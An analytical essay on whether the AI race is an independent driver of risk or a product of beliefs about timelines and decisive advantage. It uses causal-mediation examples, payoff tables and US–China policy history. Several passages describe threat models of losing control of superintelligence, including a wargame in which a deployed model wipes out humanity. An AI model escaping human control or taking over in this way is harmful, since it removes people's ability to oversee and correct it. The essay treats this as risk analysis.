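# Is the AI race an independent cause of risk, or a product of beliefs about timelines and advantage?

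## What is being asked: race intensity, beliefs and independent causes

The AI race is the competition among AI companies, and among the governments that back or regulate them, to be the first to build the most capable AI. People in industry, government and research often cite it as the reason developers take risks. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the usual mechanism. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each wants to rank as high as possible. If one spends less on safety to go faster, its expected ranking rises and the others' rankings fall, which gives them a reason to spend less too. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but all of them have built riskier systems.

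Another account is that companies and states race because their leaders believe that AI able to transform the economy and the balance of power is near, that whoever builds it first will gain a permanent advantage, and that the market will go to one winner. Without those beliefs there would be little to race for. The race might then be only a result of the beliefs, with no effect of its own on risk. Anyone estimating the risk needs to know whether that is so, because counting both the beliefs and the race may mean counting one danger twice. Anyone trying to reduce the risk also needs to know, because they have to choose between working on the rivalry and working on the beliefs.

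### Race intensity

Race intensity is how strongly developers or states put speed relative to rivals ahead of other aims. It shows in spending, the pace of releases and safety work that developers cut short.

This definition has to leave out what the racers expect to win. If a race required them to expect a decisive advantage over everyone else, beliefs would cause races by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It says an actor races to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) if its decisions about advanced AI come mainly from the goal of getting there faster than others. It adds that a race needs a finishing line, which a decisive advantage would supply, and that there is no GDP race. This narrower definition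 suits the paper's argument against racing for such an advantage.

An observer could in principle tell whether AI developers are racing by comparing the speed they choose separately with the speed they would choose together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison in an economic model of three competing labs. In the model, the labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months. The comparison separates racing from ordinary impatience, because impatient labs would also hurry somewhat under a common rule. Nobody can observe the world with the common rule, so the 69-month figure comes from the model.

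The signs that people can observe are harder to read. Take release dates. In the sample behind *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), Anthropic released 8 of the 30 frontier versions, and the median one came a week after a rival's frontier release. That looks like a company reacting to its competitors. But the leading developers in the sample release about six times a year. If four rivals each did so on random dates, the median time since the last rival release would be ten or eleven days with nobody reacting to anybody. (With fewer rivals, or fewer releases that count as frontier ones, the chance figure rises and a week looks more like a response.)

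A single case does not settle the question either. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, Anthropic followed within days with Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a public leaderboard. Some commentators suspect that American labs hold back finished models so they can respond quickly to a rival's release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) calls the sequence consistent with that strategy but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Even if labs do this, they may have tested the model thoroughly while holding it back, so a quick release is not necessarily careless.

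To judge whether states are racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look for behaviour that a state serious about racing would stop. In 2025 they concluded that no race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in cutting-edge systems, talent still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers published the weights of many frontier models. Of the signs of racing, cuts to safety work bear most directly on risk, but they are the hardest for outsiders to see because companies seldom announce the tests they dropped.

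### Beliefs about the prize, the danger and the rival

A timeline belief is an actor's estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder lastingly dominate all rivals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the lead is large enough for "complete world domination". A winner-take-all market is one in which a small lead in quality or time brings nearly all the profit. Advantage beliefs are beliefs that being first brings a decisive advantage or wins a winner-take-all market. A defence ministry will care mostly about decisive advantage, and an investor mostly about winner-take-all markets.

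Believing that AI could give a state a decisive military advantage means accepting two strong assumptions, set out in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The first is that AI capability will jump suddenly, because with gradual progress other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. The second is that the new AI will undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still threaten retaliation has not lost decisively. The usual reason for expecting such a jump is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. This is also a reason for expecting powerful AI soon, so people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the other.

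Belief in a market advantage from arriving early comes in degrees. In Gan's model, one parameter sets how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. At zero, arriving early makes no difference, and as the parameter grows, the first lab to arrive becomes almost certain to win. Gan's fitted value lies well between these extremes. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A company can therefore have a reason to hurry without believing that the market is winner-take-all.

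Beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and what rivals will do are easy to confuse with beliefs about timelines and advantage. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why they need separate treatment. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A state that cares above all about its survival would build, since 10% is less than 20%. If it instead put the chance of China going ahead at 5%, or its own chance of losing control at 30%, holding back would be safer, even though the timeline and the prize had not changed.

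Beliefs about rivals are also different from actual rivalry, because people can hurry in response to a competitor they have only imagined but cannot hurry in response to a real one they haven't noticed.

### What causes the race, and what the race causes

Even if companies race only because they think AGI is near, that doesn't settle whether the race then leads a company to skip a test it would otherwise have run.

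A diagram can separate the two, with one box each for beliefs, race intensity and a risky choice, such as skipping a safety test before a release. One arrow runs from beliefs to race intensity, and another from race intensity to the risky choice. A third runs directly from beliefs to the risky choice, because a developer who thinks AI will soon cure major diseases may hurry even without a rival.

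In this diagram race intensity is a mediator, a step through which an earlier cause has its effect. *Causal mediation analysis* (Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented medical example. In it, having a regular source of care lowers diabetic patients' risk of complications by 14.4%. Of this, 8.1 points come from quicker appointments and 6.3 from other routes, such as better continuity of care. The quicker appointments lower the risk even though they result from having a regular source of care. Similarly, a race can add risk even if beliefs cause it entirely.

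Beliefs are also a common cause of racing and risky choices, meaning that they increase both. Even if race intensity had no effect on risky choices, racing companies would still skip more tests than other companies, because the beliefs that make them race also make them skip tests. A correlation between racing and recklessness is therefore weak evidence that racing causes the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that when disasters occur together, an analyst has to find out whether one failure spread to the next or a shared cause produced them all.

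A moderator changes how strongly one factor affects another. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not all race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* attributes this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which make failures expensive for the company responsible. In the diagram, these pressures weaken the arrow from race intensity to the risky choice. In the main example in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the race is a cause, because developers cut planned safety evaluations short after a rival's announcement. The paper nevertheless lists race dynamics under "risk amplifiers", which sounds like a moderator.

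Race intensity may also affect beliefs. An executive who watches competitors spend enormous sums may conclude that they know something, and shorten his own timeline. This feedback makes the diagram ambiguous until each box has a date. Fernainy and colleagues stress that mediation analysis assumes the cause comes before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. For example, beliefs in January can cause racing in June, which can change beliefs by the following January.

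An independent driver is a cause that changes risky choices even when the beliefs behind it stay fixed. A driver can be independent whatever its origins. Some people think beliefs create the race, some think rivalry creates it whatever anyone believes, and others think beliefs and rivalry feed each other. They disagree mainly about what causes race intensity. Whether the race is an independent driver depends on the effect of race intensity on risky choices, which formal race models are meant to measure.

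### A worked example

Suppose an actor's chance of skipping a safety test depends on whether it holds strong beliefs about timelines and advantage and whether it has a close rival. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Chance of skipping the test | Close rival | No close rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong beliefs | 60% | 30% |
| Weak beliefs | 20% | 10% |

Half of all actors hold strong beliefs. Of these, 80% have a close rival, compared with 20% of the others. Strong believers skip the test 54% of the time (0.8 × 60 plus 0.2 × 30) and weak believers skip it 12% of the time (0.2 × 20 plus 0.8 × 10), a gap of 42 percentage points.

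If strong believers kept their convictions but had close rivals only as often as weak believers do, they would skip the test 36% of the time (0.2 × 60 plus 0.8 × 30) instead of 54%. So 18 points of the gap come from strong believers having close rivals more often, and the other 24 would remain.

That split depends on where one starts. Give the weak believers rivals as often as strong believers have them, and their figure rises from 12% to 18%, which is only 6 points. The other 36 now belong to the direct path. Neither calculation contains a mistake. A close rival adds 30 points to a strong believer's chance of skipping the test and 10 points to a weak believer's, so the effect of rivalry depends on whose rivalry one changes. (Such a pattern is plausible. Earlier contest experiments that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews found that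 people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all.)

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and neither works against the disease without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero but the total effect is not. Gan has the same problem in dividing the extra catastrophe risk of a race between two forces: the contest for the prize, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. The contest accounts for 91% of the extra risk when removed first, 39% when removed second, and about 65% on average. A claim that racing causes some percentage of AI risk therefore means little unless its author says what else stays in place.

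Now suppose that beliefs are the whole cause of the race, so that every strong believer has a close rival and no weak believer does. Strong believers skip the test 60% of the time, but would skip it only 30% of the time if they held the same beliefs and had no rivals. Racing therefore doubles the risk, even though beliefs cause all of the racing. An outside observer couldn't measure this effect, because there are no strong believers without rivals to compare with. Evidence on the question has to come from cases where strong believers lack close rivals or weak believers have them.

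In the original example, an analyst who treats beliefs and racing as separate risk factors and adds their effects will overstate the total. Actors with a close rival skip the test 52% of the time and actors without one 14%, a gap of 38 points. Adding the 42 points for beliefs gives 80. But going from weak beliefs and no close rival to strong beliefs and a close rival raises the rate from 10% to 60%, or 50 points. The sum is too large because most actors with close rivals are also strong believers, so the 38 points already include much of the effect of belief. With beliefs fixed, a close rival adds 20 points on average.

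Risk surveys make it easy to count the pursuit of advantage twice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, lists "competitive dynamics" as its own category and defines it as rapid development meant to maximize strategic or economic advantage. The category therefore already includes the pursuit of advantage. Listing competitive dynamics separately does no harm unless someone then adds it to a second entry for beliefs about advantage.

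With more than one risky choice, the error can be in the opposite direction. Suppose each actor also decides whether to release a model before securing it against theft. The probabilities for the four groups are the same as before, and the two choices are independent within each group. Overall, actors make each risky choice 33% of the time. How often does an actor make both?

| Method | Both risky choices |
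| --- | --- |
| Square the overall 33% | 10.9% |
| Allow for rivalry but not for beliefs | 14.5% |
| Allow for beliefs but not for rivalry | 15.3% |
| Allow for both | 16.1% |

Squaring the average misses about a third of the cases, because the same actors tend to make both choices. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns more generally that people may treat the premises of many-step arguments as less correlated than they are. Accounting for beliefs alone recovers most of what was missing, and accounting for rivalry alone recovers nearly as much, because the two partly overlap. Recovering the last 0.8 of a point requires both. A risk estimate should therefore include racing alongside beliefs, but as a step that partly depends on them. Adding the raw effect of racing to that of beliefs would overstate the risk of one bad choice. Estimates of the risk of several bad choices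 together will be too low if they ignore what those choices have in common.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether a rival makes an actor race depends on the payoffs, and two simple games cover most of the argument. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs for the view they oppose, with A's payoff first in each cell:

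| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. A does better by racing in both cases, so it races whatever it believes B will do.

In a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only from fear that it is not. Katzke and Futerman think this the better model of a race to superintelligence:

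| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here. A's choice depends on the probability p that it assigns to B holding back. Restraint is worth 10p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice for A whenever p is above one ninth, about 11%. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are only illustrative, but Katzke and Futerman's general point holds that the worse mutual racing is compared with mutual restraint, the less each side needs to trust the other to choose restraint.

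Which game the actors are in depends largely on what they believe about the prize and the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this by revising their payoff table. They first lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because A still does better by racing whether B restrains (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing and restraint now tie when B restrains, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but racing still does at least as well as restraint in every case, and A would be indifferent only if certain that B will restrain. Trust in B's restraint can give A a reason to restrain only if the lone racer's payoff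 falls below 3.

Fear of a dangerous race does not by itself make restraint rational, because an actor can believe that a race between two would be catastrophic and still want to race alone. Restraint is rational only if the payoff from racing alone is also lower, either because the prize is smaller than claimed or because the technology is dangerous even if the winner is unopposed. Katzke and Futerman make the second case. They still assume that the technology would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that a state alone in front would risk being attacked, losing control of its own system and losing its democracy.

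Timelines also affect the incentive to race. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain restraint because anyone who races in one round faces retaliation in later ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that very rapid progress makes AI development more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to hold back.

The difference matters for agreements on pacing, which deliberately limit how fast the most capable AI models improve, without stopping development. In a trust dilemma, imperfect inspection may be enough, because verification only has to keep each side's confidence in the other above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, even perfect inspection would not be enough, because each side would race even if it saw the other comply. An agreement there needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

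## The case that beliefs create the race

An actor races only if it sees a prize, a deadline and a rival who seems to be racing too. In AI, all three are estimates, because nobody has built the technology that would bring a decisive advantage, its arrival date is a forecast, and outsiders see only part of what a rival is doing. On the view that beliefs create the race, countries and companies would compete over AI even without these beliefs, as they do over cars or aircraft, but the competition becomes a race only once enough people believe in a particular prize, deadline and rival.

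Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the advice that a state should race to AGI: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive advantage, that a state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to race. Any of these could be false while the others are true. For example, a government might expect AGI in two years but think it will spread like electricity, in which case getting it first would bring little advantage. Another might expect AGI to bring world domination, but not until 2090, and so have no urgent reason to race.

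The prize also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case the leader would have to stay far ahead, despite theft and sabotage, rather than just arrive first. States can also misjudge a rival's strength, as Americans did around 1960 when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

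### How one side's racing affects the other

A common argument for racing is that the rival will race anyway. Most of the danger then exists whatever one does, so one might as well try to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether this would be right if the rival were certain to race. They deny that any rival is. A state that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is no longer possible. A government that assumes its rival will race, and acts on the assumption, can therefore make it true. (If the rival's response then confirms the government's fears, the result is a self-reinforcing spiral.)

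Their payoff tables leave this effect out, as they acknowledge, but it is easy to add. Once they allow for catastrophe and a smaller prize, their payoffs are 3 for mutual restraint or for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose B holds back with probability q if A holds back, and with probability r if A races. Holding back is then worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r.

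If A's choice has no effect on B, q equals r and restraint is never better than racing. But if B would hold back 20% of the time against a racing A, racing has an expected payoff of 1.4, and restraint is better if B would reciprocate it more than 47% of the time. With the same 20%, restraint can be better even under the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, where racing alone brings 4 and mutual racing 2, but only if B would reciprocate more than 80% of the time.

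So a great deal depends on how strongly one side's conduct affects the other's. B also has to see what A is doing before it commits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the effect is substantial, but they infer this from incentives rather than measuring it.

A state that holds back can also influence its rival by offering joint safety rules, or by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. The threat works only if the rival thinks the state regards superintelligence as decisive or extremely dangerous, and would therefore carry out the sabotage. If everyone stopped believing in superintelligence, they would lose a reason to enforce restraint as well as a reason to race.

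### The same beliefs as reasons for restraint

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and ask what else follows.

One consequence is a risk of war. If a project threatens to neutralise a nuclear power's deterrent, that power has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The adversary might not attack if it had not grasped what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to race against it. The racing state could try to hide its progress, but this is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centres. The adversary might also hold off because it expects to win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety. Better security would keep spies from erasing the lead, but it would also give the adversary more reason to attack.

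Some advocates of racing want a lead for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and work harder on controlling its systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. If Katzke and Futerman are right, the lead meant to give the United States time for safety work would provoke such an attack.

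Rendall and colleagues are less sure that an attack would come, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. This weakens the argument about war, but it fits the view that beliefs matter most, since leaders who do not believe in superintelligence have no reason to attack or to race.

Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage makes losing control worse and more likely. The system could defeat every military, and methods that controlled weaker systems might fail after the sudden jump in capability that such an advantage requires. Even if people kept control of the system, the few in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

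If they are right, the race is a trust dilemma, and what each side believes about its rival determines whether it races. It is then unclear whether knowing the dangers would restrain anyone who distrusts the other side.

A simulation in Paris suggests that a warning of catastrophe might not stop a race. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes how twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams representing powers such as the United States compete to build AGI. The moderator warned them that without spending on safety research, a catastrophe was only a matter of time. They distrusted one another and kept racing, until one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe and the model wiped out humanity. This was a single session, and the game's rules assume that very powerful AI is near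 and probably dangerous. Nobody played a version with weaker assumptions, so the session can't show whether the players raced because of those beliefs or because they had opponents.

### Different beliefs, different strategies

If beliefs determine strategy, people who disagree about superintelligence should recommend different things. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the published views of researchers and industry leaders into three doctrines:

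| Doctrine | What its holders expect | How they approach AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Superintelligence comes soon, its makers control it, and the first to build it dominates everyone else | Get there first and keep others from doing so |
| Extinction | Superintelligence comes soon and escapes human control | Solve the control problem before a catastrophe happens |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power | Stay competitive for the sake of prosperity |

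People who hold the dominance doctrine and those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree on timing. Believing in a short timeline therefore does not make someone favour racing, and many who expect extinction want development to pause. The two groups differ mainly over whether the makers of superintelligence could control it.

A government's idea of victory also matters. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government preparing for a war fought with AI has good reason to keep its best systems away from third countries, which might leak them. A government that wants economic supremacy is more like a country trying to secure oil.

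This evidence is weaker than it looks. Amadori and colleagues expect the doctrines to lead to different policies, but they did not tally what each group recommends. Many experts also fit more than one category. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written about turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", which fits the dominance doctrine, but the paper also cites him as an example of the replacement doctrine. And someone who wants to race for other reasons may adopt the doctrine that justifies racing.

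### How the beliefs reached Washington

Concern that talk of a race could itself be dangerous predates ChatGPT. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They thought the narrative reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

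ÓhÉigeartaigh has since gone further. In his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He disputes this account of China but, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, calls it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

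*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, traces how these ideas spread. According to the article, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together they implied that the United States had to stop China from building AGI first, and policy settled on restricting China's supply of advanced chips. In Transformer's view, the administration's position owed much to a cluster of people and organisations that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the think tanks CSET and RAND.

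TIME's reporting supports part of this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process across several departments to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials played American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room. So senior officials took AGI seriously and saw it as a contest with China. But the details are classified, and Sullivan's account does not show that these ideas produced the chip policy. Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, saw less influence than Transformer does. They thought American politics still aimed mainly at a general technological lead over China, and that the case for a race to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced military and industrial policy.

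The dates are also awkward for Transformer's history. The Biden administration imposed its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so ideas that became popular afterwards cannot explain them. Transformer's account does allow for an earlier influence. It cites reporting by WIRED that traces the controls to a few officials, among them Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford. A handful of well-placed believers can shape policy before their beliefs are common. That would still be a case of belief causing policy, but a much narrower one than a change of mind across Washington. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded CSET and RAND. If anything, that would be a reason to play their influence down.)

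Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 brought in officials with different beliefs. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. Chip policy moved in a direction consistent with these doubts. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, described victory as a world that runs on American technology, and the government later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But the race continued. Officials still said the United States had to beat China and wanted fewer rules so that American companies could move faster.

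A defender of the view can reply that only the timeline belief had weakened. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Action Plan promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country achieved dominance in AI. The officials who doubted that AGI was near still believed that leading in AI would bring large benefits. This reply is fair, but if believing in any benefit from being ahead is enough, the view amounts to little more than the claim that people compete for things they want.

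### What the view predicts

If beliefs create the race, weakening them should reduce spending, haste and secrecy. Leaders who expect a later deadline have less to lose from a few months' delay, so they should hurry less. If they expect a smaller prize, they should cut the spending that only a decisive advantage could justify. And if they no longer think their rival is racing, they have less reason for secrecy and for controls on technology. Some of each would remain, because people who hold the replacement doctrine also want their country to compete. But if leaders lost these beliefs and went on spending and hurrying as before, that would be strong evidence against the view.

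If beliefs create the race, a country with a strong rival but without those beliefs will not race. China may be such a country. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its top economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, though they warned that it might feel forced to if the race narrative took hold.

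This is not strong evidence, because Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones, so it is hard to tell whether China sees no reason to race or lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI.

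### Were the beliefs only a justification?

Perhaps American officials and companies already wanted a rivalry with China and used these ideas to justify it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta (then Facebook), told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. By 2019, *Killer Apps*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, was already criticising the narrative of an "AI arms race". Fear of imminent AGI became common in Washington only years later.

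The chronology counts against short timelines as the origin of the rivalry, but not against beliefs about advantage, which were present early. CNAS quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and adds that this view had become commonplace in capitals around the world.

Many of the people who promoted the race also stood to gain from it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Lobbyists cited China when arguing for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to an article in Lawfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the result in Congress, arguing that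 party leaders present AI as a contest for national survival and then remove restraints that might slow its deployment. Transformer repeats a report that in 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

But a belief can cause a race even if the person spreading it is insincere. If a company exaggerates a threat and a senator votes for more spending because of it, the senator's belief has still affected the vote. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some promoters of the race believe their own story and others may be inflating it. The objection succeeds only if decision-makers did not believe the story either, or would have made the same decisions without it.

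The change of administration is the best evidence on that point, but it is ambiguous. Officials who doubted that AGI was near continued the race and gave other reasons for it, which suggests that belief in near AGI had not been essential to the race. That belief may still have mattered for the chip controls, since the same officials loosened them. But Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the move towards exporting American technology partly to businesses that could make no more money from the controls and were looking abroad. Several of the new officials came from technology investment or AI companies, so beliefs and business interests changed together, and the episode does not show which of them changed the policy.

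The objection does not rule out a narrower claim. Beliefs about AGI may explain why some Americans came to see the technological rivalry between the United States and China as a race to a single finish line, even though they do not explain the rivalry itself.

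## The case that rivalry creates the race whatever is believed

Companies that sell similar products compete for customers, and states that distrust each other compete for power. Both did so long before anyone in government took superintelligence seriously. On the view that rivalry creates the race, talk of AGI has changed how people describe this competition but not why they engage in it. If everyone stopped believing in superintelligence, OpenAI and Anthropic would still sell similar coding tools to the same businesses and the United States would still distrust China, so all of them would still hurry to develop AI.

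The claim that rivals would still hurry needs an argument. Supermarkets compete too, but people don't usually describe them as racing. Ordinary stakes produce a race only if they make rivals go faster than the pace those rivals would agree on if they could.

### Racing for an ordinary prize

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, usually with a patent as the prize. Suppose a new drug is worth $10 billion to whoever patents it. A normal research programme costs $1 billion. A crash programme costs $3 billion and finishes a year earlier, which adds $1 billion to the value of the patent. A company without rivals would choose the normal programme, because it would make a profit of $9 billion instead of $8 billion.

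Now give it an equal rival. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of getting the patent, and if only one hurries, it wins. These are the expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first:

| Patent race | B goes at normal speed | B hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes at normal speed | 4, 4 | −1, 8 |
| A hurries | 8, −1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the prize is only a drug. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so each ends up spending three times what a company without rivals would spend, and expects to make $2.5 billion instead of $4 billion.

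However, a patent rewards only the company that finishes first, while an AI company that comes second can still sell its product. Suppose the first company gets 60% of the value and the second gets 40%. If B goes at normal speed, A now makes $3.6 billion by hurrying and $4 billion by not hurrying. If B hurries, A makes $2.5 billion by hurrying too and $3.4 billion by not hurrying. So neither company races. With these costs, hurrying is always the better choice only if the first company gets more than about 68% of the value. Companies can therefore race without expecting a decisive advantage, but only if they expect to gain a good deal more by arriving early than by arriving late.

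The money also has to come reasonably soon. If the patent in the example paid off seven years later and the cost of capital were 10% a year, an even chance of winning it would be worth about $2.8 billion today, less than the $3 billion cost of the crash programme. The relevant date is when the product starts to earn money, and AI companies' products already do.

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a more general version, in which firms pay for their research at the start and spending more makes early success more likely but never certain. Each firm invests more than would be best for society because it ignores that its own success would make its rivals' work worthless. Adding rivals brings the invention sooner, although each firm then tends to invest less because it is less likely to win. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde found that if firms instead pay for research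 as they go and stop once somebody wins, each firm invests more when it has more rivals. AI companies do some of both, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay their researchers every month.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole model two firms that can adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year, so both would gain by waiting. But whoever adopts first takes business from the other, so each wants to move just before its rival does. This pushes the first adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If going first brings only a small gain, both firms may wait and adopt together later. An AI release is similar, except that waiting makes the product better or safer instead of cheaper.

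More competition does not always mean more effort. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared the patents of British companies with how competitive their industries were, and found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. A later study of American companies by Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship instead, so this inverted U may not hold everywhere. Aghion and colleagues explain it by saying that evenly matched companies innovate to escape one another, while a company far behind has little reason to catch up if competition will then wipe out its profits. If this explanation is right, the few labs at the frontier should push each other hard while others drop out.

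### Customers

AI companies already have a lot of business to lose. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Anthropic had 55% of business spending on language model APIs, nearly double OpenAI's share.

These customers can easily switch models, since Amazon's Bedrock service sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai side by side (Amazon, 2026). A company whose model falls behind can lose orders within months, which is a reason to worry whatever it believes about AGI. But easy switching also makes a lead less valuable than in a patent race, where the winner keeps the prize, because customers can switch again when the next good model comes out.

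Competition for customers may also shorten safety work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He notes that outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He grants that better testing procedures explain some of the change. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did, which ties those safeguards to what rivals do rather than to when AGI arrives.

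Brundage says his argument does not depend on concepts like AGI. That is true of the mechanism he describes but less true of his evidence, which comes from companies whose leaders mostly expect AGI soon.

### Investors and researchers

Developing frontier models takes more money than most companies can earn in time, so they also have to compete for capital. Anthropic raised $107 billion through its stock market listing in November 2026 and a private placement alongside it. Pejic argues that this has made things harder for OpenAI, because investors can now compare the two companies, and OpenAI has lower revenue and much larger losses. If more money means better models, as he thinks, a company that grows slowly will raise less and fall further behind.

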